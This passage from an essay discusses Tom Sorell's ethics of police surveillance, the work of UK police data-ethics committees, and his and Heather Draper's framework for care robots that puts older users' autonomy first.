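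In a statement for the 2014 submission, the product director said that "this forum did contribute to the evolution of our privacy solution". This modest claim is believable, but Birmingham's research probably deserves less credit than the submission implies. By the university's own account, the preventive policing paper informed only the meetings after July 2009, and the paper on detection technology only those after May 2010. Scheinin had made his suggestion before either paper informed the meetings. Sorell's main contribution here was to bring a human rights lawyer and a scanner company together.

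The ranking handles secret surveillance poorly. Trust and chill depend on what people believe, so a technology that nobody has heard of can't chill anyone, and a government could get a good score by keeping its programme secret. Intrusion and error don't depend on publicity in this way, which is a reason to give them more weight when the police work in secret.

### SURVEILLE, bulk data and spying on allies

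SURVEILLE widened the subject from terrorism to serious crime in general. The European University Institute's *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4* sets out its ethical principles alongside the legal ones. Surveillance is justified in principle when it protects citizens' vital interests from a genuine threat. These interests include survival, freedom from pain and freedom from debilitating addiction. Whether a particular measure is justified depends on how large and imminent the threat is.

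This covers much more than terrorism. Counting addiction as a serious harm, for example, brings in the drug trade, which rarely threatens a sudden disaster but ruins many lives slowly. As the list of vital interests grows, the restriction to serious crime depends more on which crimes count as serious, and Sorell devoted a separate article to that question, *The scope of serious crime and preventive justice* (2016).

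The University of Warwick lists among his more recent publications work on how security services collect and mine large sets of personal data. Bulk collection raises a problem for his 2009 view, which required evidence for the choice of targets, because a service that collects in bulk gathers everyone's data first and looks for targets afterwards. A defender could say that surveillance only starts when an analyst opens a particular person's file, and that the analyst needs evidence at that point. This is plausible if intrusion means scrutiny by another person, but much less plausible if the worry is a chilling effect, because people who know that the state stores all their messages may be careful about what they write even if nobody reads it.

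Sorell's *Spying on friends* (2024) concerns Angela Merkel, whose telephone the United States reportedly monitored while she was German chancellor. Nobody suspected her of a crime. Under the SURVEILLE principles, listening to her calls would be justified only if it helped protect somebody from a genuine threat to a vital interest, which would be hard to show for the leader of a friendly democracy. Governments usually defend this kind of spying by appealing to the national interest, a far looser standard.

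### What can an ethics committee do?

Sorell belongs to the data ethics committee of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, and in 2020 he became chair of West Midlands Police's general ethics committee. He is vice-chair of the Home Office's Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, now the Science and Technology Ethics Advisory Committee. He also sits on a Ministry of Defence expert group on AI, and during the Covid pandemic he served on a government scientific subcommittee on policing and security.

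The West Midlands committee began work in 2019. Its volunteer members include data scientists, lawyers, people with experience of policing and people who can speak for victims of crime. Under its terms of reference (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023), the committee gives practical advice on whether a project is scientifically valid and proportionate, how it affects individuals and what it is likely to achieve. It gives this advice at several stages, from the first proposal to possible use on the street, so it can influence a tool while the force is still building it.

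The committee can't stop a project, however, because the chief constable and the commissioner consider its advice and decide for themselves. The Home Office group is also advisory. It has worked on the requirements for a national data ethics committee for policing, according to the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group's *annual report 2022 to 2024*. The College of Policing's *Governance*, guidance for forces that build AI tools, says the group can also review high-risk uses of national significance.

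The West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel's *Annual Report 2024/25* includes a recent example of how the advice works in practice. The force asked the panel to review an algorithm it was developing to estimate how likely people with a history of stalking or harassment, as offenders or victims, were to commit or suffer a serious crime later. The panel saw the possible benefit, but it worried that the model might produce many false positives and false negatives, and that it might amount to predictive policing. It asked the force to develop the model further and come back.

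The panel had a clearer success with a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police's non-emergency number. After members raised concerns, the force made the software tell callers that they were not speaking to a person and let them switch to a human. The advice is described in the annual report as the panel's collective work, so Sorell's own part in it is unknown. The report is also the panel's account of its own success. In the same year, the commissioner's chief executive, who works for one of the people the panel advises, became a member.

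Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee's influence at length in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, and the panel cites them as praising the committee's focus on live projects. But Marion Oswald had chaired the committee, so this assessment is not fully independent either.

Sorell criticizes how such committees reason. In *AI-related data ethics oversight in UK policing* (2024), he examines a leading regional committee and a second one that might later advise police nationally. He finds that both rely heavily on necessity and proportionality. A measure is necessary if nothing less intrusive would work, and proportionate if the benefit is worth the intrusion. He suggests that committees may also need to think systematically about kinds of harm, because severe harm can create an obligation to prevent it, and AI models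 may help do so.

For example, a committee reviewing the stalking algorithm only for reasons to restrain the police will notice the man whom the model wrongly labels as dangerous, but may overlook the woman whose stalker kills her because nobody used a model that would have identified him. Sorell wants the committee to consider her too. But a duty to protect her supports using the algorithm only if it can find dangerous stalkers, so the panel was right to worry about accuracy first.

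In the 2009 DETECTER paper, Sorell mostly asked what would permit the police to intrude on someone. In 2024 he was also asking when the police might be wrong not to use a tool they could have. He hasn't given up his earlier conditions for intrusion, but the newer idea could be risky, because a police force eager to use new tools can nearly always describe a severe harm that the next one might prevent.

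### Domination and the demand for binding rules

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to surveillance at a more basic level. In *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), which she summarises in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book*, she argues that imposing surveillance on people is an act of domination. In political philosophy, domination usually means having power over others that they can't effectively control. Just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave, a person whom the police can watch at will is in a bad position even if no officer ever looks.

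Véliz's argument challenges Sorell's approach, which treats intrusion, error and chilling effects as harms that a large enough threat can outweigh. If Véliz is right, a surveillance programme that is accurate, rarely used and well meant can still wrong people by putting them in someone else's power.

Sorell's theory partly answers Véliz's argument. He rejected Hobbes's sovereign because he did not want anyone to have unchecked power, and he requires evidence, a serious crime and an ordinary trial. A police force bound by these conditions can't watch whomever it likes. But someone outside the force has to enforce them, since the target of secret surveillance doesn't know about it and can't complain. On this point, Véliz's argument counts more against the committees than against the theory, because a chief constable who is free to ignore their advice still has the power that worries Véliz.

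British campaigners have reached a similar conclusion from experience. In *Police use of AI*, written for the civil liberties group Liberty, Anna Cardoso (2026) reports that an ethics group at Avon and Somerset Police had never met, according to a 2023 records request. The force said this was because it had produced no model with potential ethical issues. Yet it had helped to build risk-scoring models from a database that covered more than 90% of Bristol's population and included mental health records and data on free school meals.

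In 2025, West Midlands Police banned fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, relying on intelligence that included false information from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Officers had not checked the information properly. The force's much-praised panel is badly placed to catch such errors because it reviews projects, and an officer who types a question into a chatbot may not think of that as a project.

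Cardoso wants an overall law on police technology, rules on what forces may buy, and a regulator with the power to hold them to account. Others made similar demands when the Home Office consulted on a new legal framework for biometrics and facial recognition. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), from a research project on police AI, proposes statutory tests of necessity, proportionality and scientific validity that vary with the purpose and the level of risk. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, also asks for a meaningful regulatory regime in *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*. In February 2026, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones stated the government's position that ethical decisions about AI belong to individual chief constables (*Law and Order*, 2026).

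Sorell's conditions would fit well into a statute of this kind. DETECTER's final conference in 2011 had already produced recommendations on thresholds for authorising surveillance, on watch-lists and on how far the police should rely on automated profiles. But a law based only on necessity and proportionality would repeat the gap that Sorell finds in the committees' reasoning in his 2024 paper, and might leave out the people whom the police fail to protect.

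He would find it harder to agree with *End Pre-Crime*, Open Rights Group's campaign to ban technology that predicts crime. The group argues that the police have more records on communities they already over-police, so a model trained on those records will send them back to the same places. Sorell approves of evidence-based profiling, so he would not support a complete ban. But records that mainly show where the police have been looking are poor evidence of who is dangerous, so many existing systems would fail his test. Two of the Bristol models turned out to be inaccurate and unfit for operational use, but the authorities had used them for years before dropping them. A binding rule could have required a check before the models went into service.

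## What did he conclude about care robots?

Sorell thinks a robot in an older person's home should normally do what that person wants, even if this is a little dangerous or annoys the family. He developed this view with Heather Draper, a medical ethicist then at the University of Birmingham, and they tested it on older people and carers in three countries. They began with simpler equipment, which raised the question of when it is acceptable to watch someone. Sorell knew this question well from DETECTER.

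### Is telecare a form of state surveillance?

Telecare is the use of sensors, alarms and video links to monitor or help people at home from a distance. A sensor can register a fall, a long stay in the bathroom or a front door that opens at an odd hour, and alert a remote centre. Some British users have complained of a "Big Brother", and the comparison has some basis. *Telecare, surveillance, and the welfare state* (Sorell and Draper, 2012) points out that people with dementia who tend to wander may wear the same kind of electronic tag as terrorist suspects under house arrest.

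Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, reject the charge that telecare is like surveillance by a security service, because the two have different purposes. A security service collects evidence against the people it watches, for the sake of the wider public. Telecare operators watch people with their consent, for the benefit of those being watched, and send help when there is an alert.

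Much of this depends on consent being freely given. In *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms for the development and use* (2012), a report for a robot project, Draper and Sorell mention the worry that older people may one day face a choice of "this or nothing". Andrew Eccles, who works on social policy at the University of Strathclyde, notes in *Telecare technologies and isolation* (2015) that for some people the only alternative to telecare has been an institution. Someone who accepts sensors to stay out of a care home has consented, but not very freely.

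A different criticism draws on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how institutions shape people's conduct by observing them. Guta, Gagnon and Jacob (2012) replied to the telecare paper in the same issue of the journal, in *Using Foucault to Recast the Telecare Debate*. In *Treatment adherence redefined*, Gagnon, Jacob and Guta (2013) applied Foucault's ideas to a microchip that tracks patients from inside the body. They argued that such devices discipline people with chronic illnesses and help to govern the health of whole populations.

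If they are right, a kind purpose isn't enough to justify monitoring, because people who know that others are checking on them may start to behave as the checkers would like. Eccles points out that people who wear fall detectors may move about less, to avoid setting them off and looking frail, and then lose strength. This is much like the chilling effect of police surveillance, though nobody intends it.

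Sorell and Draper's best answer is to send alerts to the householder herself, if she is of sound mind. They prefer "smart home" equipment that tells her about an overflowing bath or a missed tablet and lets her decide what to do. She then has less reason to pretend for anyone else's benefit.

Draper and Sorell think isolation is a stronger objection to telecare than intrusion. Governments like telecare partly because it is cheaper than human care, and families may visit less if they know a sensor is monitoring their relative. In *Telecare, remote monitoring and care* (2013), they add that remote monitoring can free carers' time but seems to fall short of care. It can also send carers more and more information, which may undermine the independence it was meant to protect.

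Some evidence supports the worry about isolation. Eccles describes research in which telecare users set off door alarms to talk to the call centre. Managers thought this "inappropriate" and discussed taking the alarms away. The savings are doubtful too. A British trial of telecare and remote health monitoring, which cost the government about £31 million, found that telecare did not significantly reduce people's use of health or social care.

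### Why presence is not care

ACCOMPANY, an FP7 project that ran from 2011 to 2014, tried to offer practical help and company. Its engineers adapted the Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot with an arm and a tablet computer, for people who live alone and are becoming frail but are of sound mind. The robot could fetch a drink, remind its user of appointments and learn when they usually got up. Project partners in Siena gave it an "empathic mask", a face on the tablet that looked displeased if the user was impatient. Draper and Sorell led the work on ethics (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014, *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*).

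Sorell and Draper asked what a robot adds to cheaper equipment, and their main answer was "presence". A thing has presence if being near it stops a person from feeling alone. A child alone in a room with a bed will probably still feel alone, but a familiar cuddly toy can change that, even one worn down to a lump of cloth. A television doesn't usually have this effect unless there is a person on the screen. The Care-O-bot has what they call "sophisticated presence" because it also follows its user around, reacts to her and sometimes starts an interaction.

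Presence falls far short of care, since even a cuddly toy has presence and nobody would call it a carer. In their 2012 report, Draper and Sorell wrote that the care older people might value highly requires more than even a capable Care-O-bot could give, and they doubted that a robot that could provide it would be on sale soon.

They also doubted that an expensive humanoid was the right machine to build. It combines company, monitoring and lifting in one body, but Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to stroking, can also provide presence, and video calls provide contact with real people. They wrote that once cost is considered, there may be nothing to recommend the humanoid over a mixture of simpler devices. They added in 2014 that visits in person might be best of all, though these take time and money.

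One year into a three-year project, Draper and Sorell told their partners in writing that the project's robot, the Care-O-bot, was probably a poor choice. The project kept the robot. They were therefore free to say something unwelcome but could not change the basic decision, which is relevant to the worry that embedded ethicists may go easy on their partners.

### Why autonomy comes first

The framework that Sorell and Draper proposed for designing care robots has six values:

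- autonomy: being able to set one's own goals in life and choose the means to them
- independence: being able to carry out one's goals without others' permission or help
- enablement: having the means to achieve one's goals, or access to them
- safety: being able to avoid pain or harm easily
- privacy: being able to pursue one's goals unobserved
- social connectedness: regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet

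Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy from independence with the example of a man who chooses a life at sea but needs a shipping company to employ him. His choice is autonomous, but he would be an independent sailor only if he owned a boat. Similarly, many older people know what they want but need someone else's help to get it.

When the values conflict, autonomy should normally take priority. The argument starts from how people treat younger adults. A forty-year-old man who is forgetful, or who has lost some mobility in an accident, still decides how to live and may make his own mistakes. So forgetfulness and limited mobility can't be good reasons to take decisions away from a woman of eighty. Only a serious loss of mental capacity could justify that, and the framework doesn't cover people with such a loss.

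Sorell and Draper think a robot should refuse a user's request to be dropped off a balcony, because it couldn't normally tell whether she was competent to make it. But most risks are much smaller, and they don't think safety should always come first. They think someone who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be able to turn off the robot's reminders about the frame. A fall is more serious at 90 than at 45, but if the robot intervenes whenever its user might fall, she will have very little left to decide.

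Their framework therefore conflicts with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot that followed this law literally would have to stop her from getting up without the frame.

Autonomy also takes priority over social connectedness, because contact that the user hasn't chosen can give power to busybodies. Suppose an older man uses his equipment to arrange visits from a younger woman, and his family suspects she is after his money. Sorell and Draper point out that if he were middle-aged, his family's disapproval wouldn't normally decide the matter, even if his daughter cooked his meals and did his laundry. On their view, the robot shouldn't report the visits or keep the woman out.

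The family may be right about her, and a man who loses his savings will have fewer choices afterwards, but this is true at any age. His relatives can warn him, and they can go to the police if they have evidence of fraud, but they can't use his own robot to spy on him.

Sorell and Draper would even let the user decide, within limits, what counts as an emergency. Their 2012 report mentions a man who took out his hearing aids for a nap and didn't answer the door or the telephone. Eventually the fire brigade was called to break the door down. A worn alarm avoids this kind of mistake because only the wearer sets it off. But an unconscious wearer can't do so, and other people disagreed with Sorell and Draper most about this case.

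### What the focus groups thought

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report how 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK reacted to the problems the framework is meant to solve. There were 55 older people, aged from 62 to 95, 30 informal carers such as relatives and friends, and 38 paid carers. They met in 21 groups, each made up of one kind of participant, and the organisers at the four sites worked from a common set of prompts. Nobody saw the six values beforehand. Instead, the groups discussed four stories about people who live with a Care-O-bot:

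- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers. She ignores the robot's suggestions that she walk about, and tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, has one friend he talks to about fishing. His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online forum.
- Nina, 70, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since a stroke. Her robot won't help until she asks politely.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays poker online through the robot. He won't let it tell his daughters-in-law when he falls, though he once lay on the floor for hours and became ill.

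The participants mostly agreed with the philosophers. Older people, relatives and paid carers all thought that age alone was no reason to take away someone's choices, and they tended to put autonomy above the other values except safety. But they preferred to avoid a clash. Older people looked for compromises, relatives relied on persuasion, and paid carers talked about negotiation and were less willing to give way. Carers also tended to assume that older people would reject a robot, but the older people didn't object to having one.

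Louis's falls produced the clearest disagreement. The predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if he had told it not to. Most participants would give him some time to get up first, and perhaps let him choose whom it called, but they wouldn't let him turn the alarm off completely. Draper and Sorell concluded that safety may matter more than they had supposed. This was a fairly small change, since the 2014 framework already allowed that a robot might sometimes report a fall against its user's wishes.

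In Nina's case the participants gave more weight to autonomy than Sorell and Draper, who had suggested that a robot that encouraged good manners might do its user good even if she didn't like it much. The participants generally saw this as an attempt to change what she was like, and disapproved. I'm inclined to agree with them, since rudeness to a machine hurts nobody and Nina's daughter can object to any rudeness towards her.

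The participants were also more relaxed about trickery. One suggested that Frank's daughter could open the fishing forum on the robot and pretend she had pressed the wrong button. Draper and Sorell (2014) note in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* that many participants counted such subterfuge as persuasion, whereas moral philosophers usually think deliberate deception undermines autonomy. The trick is mild, but Frank has already said he is too old to make new friends, and his daughter would be avoiding his answer instead of replying to it.

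Participants doubted that a robot could persuade anybody. They expected it to repeat itself until the user gave in, which they thought was closer to coercion. Their doubt was reasonable in 2014, when the Care-O-bot could barely hold a conversation, but a robot that runs a current language model can give reasons and answer objections. The ranking of autonomy still makes sense for such a robot, and may matter more, because a user may notice a clumsy robot's nagging more easily than a fluent robot's steering.

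The study can't show how common any of these opinions are, because the groups were small and the UK had only one group of informal carers and one of paid carers. Draper and Sorell admit that they wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between their own six values, which almost certainly biased the results. They also did much of the coding themselves and looked for those values in the transcripts. It is therefore not very surprising that no important new value emerged. The disagreement about Louis is more informative, since nothing in the design pushed people towards it.

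### Agreements and privacy

Draper and Sorell concluded that the framework needed practical rules more than revision. They mainly proposed making an agreement with the user before the robot arrives, an idea some participants also came up with on their own. The user would learn what the robot can do, say which functions she wants and try living with it. She could normally stop it from sharing information with particular people. If she later refused to cooperate, the authority that supplied the robot could discuss taking it back.

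The agreement also gives the robot some power over her. If she accepted the robot on the understanding that it would help her do things for herself, it may refuse to fetch a drink she could get on her own. Draper and Sorell write that the "autonomously agreed contract trumps the lazy autonomous choice of the moment". They also suggest that it may not be wrong for a robot to "take control" when a user resists rehabilitation, provided she understood and accepted this in advance.

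This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their view. People change their minds for good reasons, and exercises that sounded bearable in an office may turn out to hurt. Physiotherapy patients can stop using a machine that hurts them. The agreement is also weakest when the "this or nothing" worry is strongest, as in the case one informal carer in the study imagined, where older people sign up to a robot instead of going into a care home. A rule that the older person can always stop the robot, but may lose it if she never cooperates, would keep most of what is useful in the proposal.

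Draper and Sorell came to think that a robot may intrude on privacy less than a person does. A human carer who notices an unexpected guest in the bed will draw conclusions and may gossip, while a robot has no interest in the guest. The danger to privacy comes from the people who can read the robot's records. They conclude that Marie's nurse shouldn't use those records to check Marie's story without her consent, because patients without robots can also mislead their nurses.

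They also consider letting users switch off the monitoring for short periods. This would give users more privacy, but it could make an older person less safe, because an abusive carer could force them to switch it off. They leave open whether users should have this option.

### Is the framework too individualistic?

Some critics think that autonomy is the wrong starting point for any ethics of care. Eccles makes this case against telecare ethics in general. He draws on the ethics of care, a tradition rooted in feminist thought that starts from people's dependence on one another. Even a person who lives "independently" with sensors needs someone to read the data and come when she falls. He thinks that frameworks built on individual rights tend to leave out loneliness, and he would like more alternatives to technology, such as German schemes in which older and younger people share housing.

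Sorell and Draper had anticipated a similar objection, that their framework accounts for carers' threats to an older person's autonomy but not for the hard work and sacrifice of caring. Perhaps a person's choices should count for less the more they limit the choices of others. They reply that they are designing a robot only for people with moderate disabilities and sound minds, so the hardest conflicts with carers don't arise. In general, they say, carers must justify any right to know about an older person's life or to veto her decisions.

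Louis's case shows that this reply was too quick. He is the kind of user the project was meant to help, yet his refusal to have an alarm left his daughters-in-law taking turns to look after him. Draper and Sorell later conceded that people who depend on others' goodwill have a reason not to add to the burden unnecessarily, and that informal carers' interests should play some part in the negotiations before a robot is introduced. But those interests cover only the care itself, so Louis's daughters-in-law may ask for an alarm but can't protect their inheritance by stopping him from playing poker.
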